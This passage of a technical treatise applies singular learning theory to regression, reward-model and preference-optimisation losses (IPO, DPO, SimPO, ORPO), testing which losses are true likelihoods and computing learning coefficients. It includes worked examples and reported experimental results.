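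This calculation gives every real y the same weight, and no other weighting works. Suppose that the integral of c(y) exp(−(y − r)²) over y is the same for all r in some interval. Expanding the square shows that the integral of c(y) exp(−y²) exp(2ry) is then proportional to exp(r²) on that interval. This determines c(y) exp(−y²) up to a constant factor, so c must be constant. Squared error is therefore a likelihood only for an outcome that can take any real value.

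### What the variance does

Assuming a variance of σ² multiplies the squared error by 1/(2σ²). Like any positive factor, this changes the effective sample size but not λ, so halving σ has the same effect as having four times as much data. Changing the units of the outcome also changes the effective sample size. Converting ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale divides every squared error by 16, so if σ stays the same, 16,000 ratings sharpen the posterior about as much as 1,000 did before.

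The factor does affect how well the posterior predicts. Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, weights parameters by exp(−βH), where H is half the total squared error, and does not tie β to the true noise variance σ². Averaging the network's output over this distribution gives a prediction. Half its expected squared error on new data exceeds the unavoidable part by about

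((λ − ν)/β + νσ²)/n.

The singular fluctuation ν describes how much predictions vary across the posterior. If β = 1/σ², the formula reduces to λσ²/n. In a regular model, λ = ν = d/2, so the error doesn't depend on β. In a singular model with β ≠ 1/σ², the error depends on ν and β as well as λ.

If training also adjusts σ², the term ½ log σ² must stay in the loss for the loss to correspond to a likelihood. Without it, exp(−loss) integrates to σ√(2π), which depends on a parameter, and training can lower the loss just by increasing σ. With the term included, the excess loss near the optimum is comparable to the squared error of the mean plus the squared error of log σ². By the rule for sums, a single trained variance therefore adds 1/2 to λ. If the network instead predicts a variance for each input, using separate weights, this adds the learning coefficient of the variance function. If the mean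 and the variance share weights, the rule for sums does not apply.

Training the variance also requires some noise in the outcomes. If a deterministic program computes the outcomes and the network can match them exactly, the loss keeps falling as σ approaches zero, so it has no minimum unless the parameter space keeps σ away from zero.

### Noise that is not normal

Real ratings are not normally distributed around a network's output, so the Gaussian model is almost never realisable and relatively finite variance needs its own argument. For squared error the argument is short. Suppose that the network can represent the true mean outcome r₀(x). Write ε = y − r₀(x) for the noise and Δ = r(x,w) − r₀(x) for the network's error. The excess loss on one example is

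f = Δ² − 2εΔ.

The noise has mean zero at each x, so the mean of f is the mean of Δ², and the mean of f² is the mean of Δ⁴ + 4ε²Δ². If the outputs lie between −B and B and the noise variance is at most v at every x, the mean of f² is at most 4(B² + v) times the mean of f, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

Wang and Yang (2026) prove a stronger version in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, which they need for bounds at finite n. Their Lemma 3 controls the exponential moments of f as well as its mean square. It assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that for some constant σ² the mean of exp(tε) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t. All bounded noise is sub-Gaussian, with σ² = 4 for ratings from 1 to 5.

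The assumption about the mean matters more. The free energy formula failed for Watanabe's normal model in the plane, which was a squared-error model with exactly normal noise. Its curve of possible centres did not pass through the true mean, and that was enough to violate the relatively finite variance condition.

### A matrix of rank one

One of the few singular models with a known formula for λ also uses squared error. Wang and Yang study matrix completion, where the data are noisy observations of single entries, at random positions, of an unknown d₁×d₂ matrix. The model is a product UV, where U is d₁×H, V is H×d₂ and H is the inner width. The population excess loss is the squared distance between UV and the true matrix, divided by d₁d₂.

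If the true matrix is 4×4 with rank 1 and the inner width is 3, the model has 24 parameters. Half the parameter count is 12, but their Theorem 6 gives λ = 6. The proof changes coordinates near the true matrix so that, up to constant factors, the excess loss becomes a sum of 7 squares plus the squared size of the product of a 3×2 block and a 2×3 block. The squares involve 7 parameters and the product involves 12. The other 5 do not appear in this expression.

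Each of the 7 squares contributes 1/2 to λ. The smaller product must also be zero. Setting either the left or the right block to zero imposes 6 conditions, but two rank-one blocks can also have a zero product, which imposes only 5. Fewer conditions leave more volume nearby, so the rank-one case determines λ, which is (7 + 5)/2 = 6. Training may still end at a point where one block is zero and the other has full rank, and the LLC there is 6.5.

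In general, λ is half the smallest value of

h(t) = r(d₁ + d₂ − r) + t(d₁ − r) + (H − r − t)(d₂ − r − t)

for whole numbers t from 0 to H − r, where r is the true rank. The multiplicity m is the number of values of t that tie for the minimum. For the 4×4 matrix of rank 1, the results are:

| Inner width | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
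| 3 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

At width 2, the smaller product is a column times a row, and setting either one to zero imposes 3 conditions. This is the same kind of tie as in the a×b model.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived these coefficients in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, whose excess loss has the same form. The version of the formula in Liu and Suzuki (2024), *Learning under Singularity*, agrees with every row of the table. The closed form that Wang and Yang print for odd values of H + d₁ + d₂ + r disagrees with the table at width 2, giving 4.75 instead of 5, because it adds 1 to a square where their proof requires subtracting 1. Liu and Suzuki also estimated coefficients by sampling. For a 4 × 3 true matrix of rank 3, fitted with an inner width of 3, their estimate was 6.329, while the formula gives 6.

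The coefficient λ increases with the true rank. For the 4×4 matrix at width 3, it is 5, 6, 7 and 7.5 for true ranks 0 to 3. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that choosing a rank by its complexity penalty is therefore circular, because the penalty depends on the true rank. If the width is below the true rank, the model does not contain the true mean, so the formula does not apply.

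Low-rank adapters fine-tune a large model by adding a product of this kind to a frozen weight matrix. The formula also applies to them if the excess loss near its minimum is comparable to the squared distance between matrices.

### Ratings

A reward model scores responses and is often a language model that outputs a single number. When annotators give numerical ratings, one can train it by squared error. If the ratings are collected independently for a fixed set of responses, and the network can represent the mean rating, then relatively finite variance holds by the argument above.

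When k people rate the same response and their average rating is ȳ, the squared errors sum to k(ȳ − r)² plus a term that does not depend on w. If k is the same for every response, training on the averages therefore gives the same λ as training on the individual ratings and changes only the effective sample size. In both cases, n is the number of independently collected responses, not the number of ratings.

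The argument so far assumes that a rating can be any real number. If the outcome is one of the five labels 1 to 5, the sum of exp(−(y − r)²) over the labels is 1.77 at r = 3 and 1.39 at r = 5. Because the sum changes with r, the loss fails the normalisation test. Reweighting the labels cannot fix this, because the total is the same for every r only under a uniform weight over the whole real line.

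### Value heads

In reinforcement learning, a value head is an extra output that predicts, after each token, the reward the policy will receive by the end of the response. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and a target. But the rewards do not come from a fixed distribution, because the policy changes during training. The target also often includes the head's own estimate at a later token, so each update to the head changes its targets.

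One can remove both problems by freezing the policy and using only final rewards as targets. Even then, the loss is not quite the NLL of the reward. A response with T tokens has one reward y but T predictions V₁, …, V_T, with average V̄, and

Σ (y − V_t)² = T(y − V̄)² + Σ (V_t − V̄)².

Integrating exp(−loss) over the reward y leaves the factor exp(−Σ (V_t − V̄)²), which depends on the weights. For two tokens, this factor is 0.61 if the predictions are 0 and 1, and 1 if they are equal. The loss is therefore an exact NLL only if we treat the T copies of the reward as T separate real numbers that happen to be equal. Alternatively, we can keep one random token per response and predict the reward from there. This gives an exact likelihood of the reward, and averaging the squared error over the choice of token gives the usual loss divided by T. In either case, the copies are not independent, so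 n is at most the number of responses.

### IPO and its constant margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) applies squared error to data that contain no numbers. Each example is a pair of responses to one prompt, and a person has chosen one of them. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a loss that would keep the policy π near the reference policy π_ref even when people always choose the same response. For two responses y and y′, define

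h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The quantity h(y, y′) is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards y. If the person chose y, the loss is (h(y, y′) − 1/(2τ))². A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference. With two possible responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, the optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

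Every pair has the same target margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs that are hard to tell apart and weakens it for easy ones. The margin is measured relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero loss still favours that response.

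The outcome here is a binary label that records which response the person chose. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of h, so the loss is (h − m)² if the person chose y and (h + m)² if they chose y′, where m is the margin 1/(2τ). With m = 1, the sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels is 0.74 at h = 0 and 1.02 at h = 1. No weights or rescaling can make this sum constant, so IPO fails the test.

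Now let the outcome be a real number z that equals m if the person chose y and −m if the person chose y′. In both cases the loss is (z − h)², which is the NLL of a normal distribution with mean h and variance 1/2. With this outcome, IPO's objective is a conditional log-likelihood, although the data, the loss and the training are the same as before.

The real-number reading is natural in the simplest case, a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in w apart from a normalising term. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reduces IPO for this policy to ordinary linear regression on a constant target. If every direction in parameter space changes h for at least one pair, the model is regular and λ = d/2.

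Near the reference policy, IPO's loss is also nearly a conditional negative log-likelihood (NLL) for binary labels. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) derives IPO's squared loss as the second-order approximation, around h = 0, to any smooth convex preference loss that slopes downward there. One such loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), the exact NLL of a yes/no outcome with log-odds u. Its approximation is (u − 2)²/8 plus a constant. The sum of e^(−loss) over the two labels is always 1 for the exact loss, but for the approximation it is 1 at u = 0, 0.94 at the target u = 2, and 0.51 at u = 4.

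Proving relatively finite variance takes a further step for IPO, because its model may not contain the true mean. If people prefer y to y′ with probability p, the mean of z is m(2p − 1), but h is always a score for y minus a score for y′. For example, no scores can reproduce a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability 3/4. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit to this cycle is h = 0, where the policy equals the reference policy.

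The condition still holds. Differences of scores form a linear space, so the error of the best fit h₀ in that space is uncorrelated with every difference of scores. The mean excess loss is therefore the mean of (h − h₀)², and the earlier bound applies if h is bounded and the policy can represent h₀. When the data contain independent pairs drawn from a fixed source, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify h₀ as the difference between the two responses' average win rates against that source, divided by τ.

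### Choosing the outcome space

Whether squared error is a likelihood thus depends on the outcome space, and the choice of that space must be restricted, because otherwise every bounded loss would pass the test. For example, with the loss 1 − p on a yes/no outcome, the sum of exp(−loss) varies between 1.21 and 1.37. Adding a third outcome that never occurs, with exp(−loss) equal to 1.4 minus that sum, makes the total 1.4 for every p without changing the loss on the observed outcomes. But the resulting model gives the third outcome a probability of between 2 and 13 per cent, so it cannot contain the true source, and passing the test therefore provides no control over the noise.

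The normalisation test is therefore most informative when applied over the outcomes that the source can produce. Regression on continuous scores then passes, but IPO and regression on five possible ratings fail. Both failing losses can still satisfy the theorem's conditions as Gaussian models of real numbers, but only because separate arguments establish relatively finite variance.

The choice also limits which free energies we can compare. We can compare two regions of parameter space under the same IPO loss. But if we compare IPO with a likelihood of the binary labels, we are comparing a probability density with a probability, so the result would depend on the units of z.

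## Bradley–Terry losses in reward models and DPO

Preference data usually record which of two responses a person chose. Reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model, treat each choice as a yes/no outcome, whereas IPO treats it as a real number. The loss for reward models and DPO comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is an exact conditional negative log-likelihood. Because it is a likelihood of the choices rather than the responses, it can leave the probabilities of the responses largely undetermined.

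### A choice between two responses

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In a reward model, a network computes a score r for each response, and training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

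This is the yes/no model from the a×b example with d as the log-odds. Reversing the preference changes the sign of d, and σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for every d, so the loss passes the normalisation test. The prompt and both responses are inputs, so their distribution cancels as before.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which pairs of responses are collected first and annotators then label them. The data set stores each pair as "winner, loser", so the order of the pair records the outcome. Two responses A and B can be stored as (A, B) or (B, A), and the model gives these records probabilities σ(d) and σ(−d), which sum to one. Here d is A's score minus B's. This format loses only the order in which the annotator saw the responses. That would be a problem for a network that reads both responses together and predicts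 whether the first is better, because it could always answer "first". A model that computes the two scores separately and takes their difference cannot do this, since swapping the responses changes the sign of d.

### The free constant in the reward

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every difference d, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If a table holds one score for each of K responses to a prompt, the loss depends on only K − 1 independent differences. λ is then (K − 1)/2 instead of K/2, provided that comparisons link all the responses, directly or through a chain. In a neural reward model, a bias in the last layer adds the same constant to every score, so it contributes nothing to λ.

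*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that earlier work often shifted rewards to have mean zero for each prompt. The shift removes a redundant parameter without changing λ.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings. A sentiment classifier judged all six pairs of continuations for each opening, which gave 150,000 comparisons. The six pairs are not independent because they share an opening and are drawn from the same four continuations, so the sample size n is 25,000.

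If six annotators had each judged one pair, the six losses would still add up to the exact NLL of the six labels, given the continuations. But the classifier scores each continuation once, so its six labels always agree with a single ranking. Separate Bradley–Terry comparisons can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three equally scored responses, the six possible rankings have a total probability of 6/8, and the two cycles have the rest. The rankings' total approaches one when the scores are far apart. The sum of pairwise losses therefore fails the normalisation test as a loss for rankings. Keeping one random pair per prompt would give an exact likelihood with the same population loss, up to a constant factor, and so the same λ.

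The Plackett–Luce model is a likelihood for whole rankings. It builds a ranking from the top, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to e^r. For responses in the order 1, …, K, the probability is

Π_k exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K)).

The probabilities at each step sum to one, so the probabilities of all rankings do too. With two responses, the Plackett–Luce formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If e^r is 3 for A and 1 for both B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.30, while the product of the three pairwise probabilities is 0.28. The model relies on Luce's choice axiom, which requires that the odds between two responses not depend on which other responses are available.

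Some judgements give only part of a ranking. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs by the tests they pass. One program beats another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. The loss is minus the log of the total Plackett–Luce probability of all rankings consistent with these comparisons. If the possible outcomes are all partial orders of three responses, exp(−loss) sums to 7 for any scores, because each full ranking is compatible with exactly seven partial orders. The loss therefore passes the test for a conditional log-likelihood, with a weight of 1/7 on every outcome. But the policy generates the programs during training, so their distribution is not fixed.

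### Ties

Annotators sometimes judge two responses equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapt two older models to this case. The Rao–Kupper model lowers the log-odds of each win by a threshold α:

P(y₁ wins) = σ(d − α), P(y₂ wins) = σ(−d − α),

and a tie has the remaining probability. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In both models the three outcomes sum to one, so minus the log of the observed outcome's probability is an exact NLL. With α = log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

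Developers often discard ties. Under the Davidson model, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is still exactly right for the remaining choices, because the odds between the two kinds of win are still e^d. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the remaining choices do not follow Bradley–Terry. For example, with α = log 3 and d = 1, the better response wins 81 per cent of the comparisons that are not ties, whereas Bradley–Terry with the same scores gives 73 per cent.

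Keeping tied pairs but picking an arbitrary winner for each works worse in practice. For each source sentence, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations and treated the two closest in measured quality as a tie. Adding these pairs to DPO's training data as ordinary wins and losses lowered translation quality. Quality did not drop when they labelled the pairs as ties and used either of the tie models.

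### From rewards to policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preferences in two stages. It first trains a reward model, and then looks for a policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the cost of moving away from the reference policy. DPO combines both stages into one loss. Its derivation begins by defining the policy

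π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and substituting for r turns the objective for each prompt into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But the definition of π* also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

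r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is therefore one of the constants that cancel from a Bradley–Terry comparison, and the difference between the rewards of y₁ and y₂ is

d = β [log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))].

DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and minimises −log σ(d), where d = β[log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))], x is the prompt, y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one. The quantity in brackets is h from IPO, so the two methods differ only in the loss they apply to it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), so this form can represent any reward up to a function of the prompt.

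DPO trains a distribution over responses, but its likelihood is the probability of a preference label. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, describe its target as the conditional distribution of the label given the prompt and both responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the likelihood of a response is π(y|x), and raising it takes probability from other responses. DPO uses the policy's probabilities only to compute a score. The two label probabilities, σ(d) and σ(−d), sum to one, and they don't change when π(y₁|x) and π(y₂|x) are multiplied by the same factor.

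### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and that β = 1. Annotators compare only A and B, and choose A 75 per cent of the time. The reference probabilities cancel, so d = log(π(A)/π(B)). The population loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, which means π(A)/π(B) = 3.

Every policy with that ratio minimizes the loss. One is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), where A has gained probability. Another is (0.06, 0.02, 0.92), where A has lost more than four fifths of its original probability and C has nearly all of the total.

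The policy's three probabilities sum to one, so it has two free parameters, which we can take to be d and the log-odds of C against the other two responses. Near the minimum, the excess loss is about 0.094(d − log 3)² and does not depend on the log-odds of C. So the multiplicity is 1 and λ is 1/2, which is less than half the parameter count. More generally, if comparisons link K responses into c separate groups, a table of their probabilities has λ = (K − c)/2. Here the groups are {A, B} and {C}, so K = 3 and c = 2.

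The free direction corresponds to the reward of C, which the labels give no information about. The policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is the RLHF optimum if B and C have the same reward. The policy (0.06, 0.02, 0.92) is the optimum if the reward of C exceeds that of B by log 46, or about 3.8. The labels also leave the reward of C undetermined when a separate reward model is trained, so C gets whatever score the network happens to give it.

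The KL penalty in RLHF covers C, but the DPO loss does not preserve this protection. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty covering only the responses in the data leads to the same loss. Under that weaker objective, if C's reward is at least as high as those of A and B, the optimum gives A and B at most 1/e of their reference probability, or 0.12 each. The theorem does not imply that training will end there, since the full penalty also leads to this loss.

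The value λ = 1/2 assumes that the data source never includes C in a comparison. If annotators drew their pairs from the reference policy, C would appear too, and λ would be 1. A language model gives almost every response such a low probability that the difference between never and rarely sampling it has little effect at realistic n. If one comparison in 10,000 involved C, λ would be 1, but the posterior would hardly narrow in the direction those comparisons constrain until n was well above 10,000.

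### Chosen responses that lose probability

The flat direction allows the chosen response to lose probability but does not cause it to. If the three responses had separate logits, all starting at zero, the gradient would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training would stop at (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of update, in which a response gains probability if it wins more often than the current policy implies, and a response absent from the data provides no preference signal. In a neural network, however, A, B and C share parameters, so an update based on A and B can also change C's logit.

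In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a setting nearly as simple as the example. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token to indicate whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then trained them with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

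| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The loss cannot penalise this, because "Yes", like C, is not in the preference pair. Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similar internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses. When these representations are nearly the same, an update that separates the two responses barely raises the probability of the preferred one, and may raise that of a third response more.

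The effect can undo safety training. In one experiment, using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a test set from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

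Pipano and colleagues tested longer responses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent lost more in each of the next three. The figure was only 35.57 per cent for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model trained on a different data set, so the steady decline does not always occur. The Llama model's win rate against the model before this training fell from 51.8 per cent after one epoch to 34.7 per cent after four.

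These runs used β = 0.01, which puts the minimum very far from the reference policy. If one response is preferred 75 per cent of the time, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio of that response to the other by 3^(1/β). That factor is 3 at β = 1, about 59,000 at β = 0.1 (the default of Rafailov and colleagues), and about 5 × 10^47 at β = 0.01. A model can therefore train for several epochs without coming close to the minimum that λ describes.

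Pipano and colleagues propose a remedy, SquaredPO, which replaces the score β log t with β (log t)/t, where t = π/π_ref. Among summaries whose probability fell at first, the probability then fell steadily for only 4.21 per cent, and the win rate stayed near 51 per cent. The loss is still −log σ(d), so it remains an exact likelihood of the labels. The flat direction also remains, because one equation still constrains two parameters in the three-response example, and (0.06, 0.056, 0.884) is among the optimal policies. Since the minimum is not unique, the benefit must come from the path that training takes or from the prior. This agrees with the paper's proof that its condition on the score is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding the effect.

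### Unanimous labels

If annotators always choose A over B, no finite parameter minimises the loss, as with a question that everyone answers "yes". But DPO can approach the limit in more than one way. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that lowering the rejected response's probability towards zero improves the objective without bound, whatever the probability of the chosen response.

Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition for the scores in a table to be finite: for every division of the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten one in the other. A typical preference data set has one labelled pair per prompt, so it never meets this condition when each prompt has its own table of scores. A network that shares parameters between prompts may still have a finite minimum if the labels conflict across prompts.

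As in supervised fine-tuning, having only one vote per pair is not a problem for the population loss if people would disagree about the pair. But if a program supplies the labels, there may not be any disagreement. The sentiment classifier's labels were deterministic, as are the labels in the common practice of using a reward model to choose the best and worst of several responses. With such labels, the minimum again lies on the boundary of a bounded parameter space if the policy can order every pair correctly.

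### Preferences that no scores fit

Human preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The model requires that, for any three responses, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" be as likely as the reverse cycle. Hamilton and colleagues list several equivalent forms of this rule. Preferences can violate it without being cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.75. Under the model, the first two probabilities imply odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, but the true odds are 3 to 1. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly but predicts 0.90 for A against C instead of 0.75.

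The loss is still a likelihood, but the model no longer contains the source, so relatively finite variance needs its own argument. One exists whenever the possible score differences form a convex set, as they do for a table of bounded scores. Let d₀ be the best fit, and suppose that no difference exceeds B in size. Since d₀ is a minimum, moving from it towards any other d in the set cannot lower the mean loss to first order. The second derivative of the loss is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is at least s = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)), so

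mean excess loss ≥ (s/2) × mean of (d − d₀)².

The slope of log σ is never more than 1, so the excess loss f on one comparison is at most |d − d₀| in absolute value. The mean of f² is therefore at most 2/s times the mean of f. For B = 5 that constant is large, about 300, but the condition only requires it to be finite.

### A policy class that is too small

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, without this assumption, DPO finds the policy in the class whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. If the class contains no exact match, the policy DPO finds depends on those weights.

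Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A's probability and therefore lowers that of B, the best response. At β = 1, the limiting policy is (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), with a mean reward of 1.85, compared with 2 for the uniform reference policy. If all pairs are compared equally often, θ is negative and the mean reward rises to about 2.17.

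The free energy formula applies in both cases. Score differences are linear in θ and so form a convex set, which gives relatively finite variance, and λ is 1/2. The formula describes learning around the minimum of the DPO loss, even when that minimum is a poor policy. A neural network's possible score differences usually form a curved set, so the convexity argument does not apply. Relatively finite variance can then fail, as it did for Watanabe's curve in the plane.

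Shi and colleagues compare DPO and RLHF, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both methods find that policy. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, because it learns the reward first and then looks for the best available policy. If only the reward model is too small, DPO has the advantage. In each case the preference loss is a Bradley–Terry likelihood and passes the normalisation test, whether or not DPO and RLHF give the same policy.

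Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods also differ when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it favours that response by 20 to 1, β = 1, and people prefer the other response 75 per cent of the time. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 3, so the policy still favours the rejected response by 20 to 3. They regard this as a violation of a hidden assumption in DPO. But DPO's population loss has its minimum at the same odds, and the derivation does not require the optimal policy to favour the preferred response. The example is a good reason to distrust the KL-regularised objective with a bad reference policy, but it does not show that the two methods have different optima when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy class is large enough.

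### Pairs from the policy in training

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy, or from a sampler that depends on it, and asks for labels on them. The data are then no longer independent draws from a fixed source. The likelihood survives better than one might expect. Given the history, the probability of each new record is

(probability of drawing this pair) × (probability of the label, given the pair).

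The first factor depends on the policy's actual weights at that moment, not on the hypothetical w at which we evaluate the posterior, so it cancels. The second factor is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The posterior over w is therefore an ordinary Bayesian posterior, even though the pairs are neither independent nor identically distributed. This differs from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, where the generated text is the outcome rather than an input.

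Watanabe's theorem still does not apply, because it assumes a single, fixed population loss, and here the loss changes with the sampler. In the three-response example, if the policy moved to (0.06, 0.02, 0.92), about 15 per cent of its pairs would include C together with A or B. Labels on these pairs would determine the reward of C and remove the flat direction, so λ would rise from 1/2 to 1. If the policy class is too small, the minimum also moves, because its location depends on how often each pair occurs. Shi and colleagues prove that in this case online sampling does not always let DPO match the performance of RLHF, even with a sampler designed to follow the RLHF objective. Freezing the sampler for a round and analysing only that round's labels restores the theorem's conditions.

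### Flipped labels, SimPO and ORPO

Annotators make mistakes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that between 20 and 40 per cent of the pairs in modern preference data are often corrupted or inconsistent. If an annotator reports the true preference with probability η and the opposite otherwise, the recorded choice has probability

η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(−d).

This probability sums to one over the two labels, so it gives an exact likelihood even if training also adjusts η, as RE-PO does for each annotator. Training η also adds a singularity, because the probability differs from 1/2 by (2η − 1)(σ(d) − 1/2), a product of two factors like ab. If a single annotator's choices on a single pair are evenly split, the best parameters form a cross, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The labels then don't show whether the annotator is guessing or the responses are equally good. Cao and colleagues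 exclude this case when they prove that RE-PO recovers η, by assuming that the model's probabilities are not all 1/2.

Two other corrections for flipped labels fail the test. Conservative DPO gives the opposite label a small weight ε in the loss. As with label smoothing, the resulting loss is the average NLL of data with labels flipped at random, and it has a finite optimum even when preferences are unanimous. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected effect of the flips, so that the average loss on noisy data equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean data. With a known flip rate of 10 per cent, the sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels varies with d, from 1 at d = 0 to 1.42 at d = 3. If the assumed flip rate is right, rDPO still has the same population loss as the clean likelihood, and hence the same λ.

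SimPO drops the reference policy and scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token. Its loss is −log σ(u − γ), where u is the difference between the two responses' scores and γ is a fixed margin. Without the margin, this would be a Bradley–Terry likelihood, since dividing by length only changes the score. With γ = 1, the probabilities of the two labels sum to 0.54 at u = 0 and 0.90 at u = 3, so the loss is not a conditional log-likelihood over those labels. The remaining probability is that of a tie in the Rao–Kupper model with α = γ. SimPO is an exact NLL if annotators could declare ties and happened not to, but that model does not include a source that never produces ties.

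Cao and colleagues turn any preference loss into a likelihood by dividing exp(−loss) by its sum over the two labels. For SimPO, the result is the Rao–Kupper model for data without ties. For IPO, the squared terms cancel, leaving the DPO loss with β = 2/τ. In both cases the new loss differs from the original, so a free energy computed for the new loss does not describe SimPO or IPO training.

ORPO also uses no reference policy. It adds the supervised loss on the chosen response to a Bradley–Terry term, whose scores are the log-odds of each response, computed from its average probability per token. The Bradley–Terry term passes the test, but the sum of the two terms does not, because lowering the probabilities of both responses with d fixed leaves σ(d) and σ(−d) unchanged but reduces the total of exp(−loss) over the two labels. The supervised term penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability,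 so it removes the freedom DPO leaves to lower both probabilities without changing the loss.

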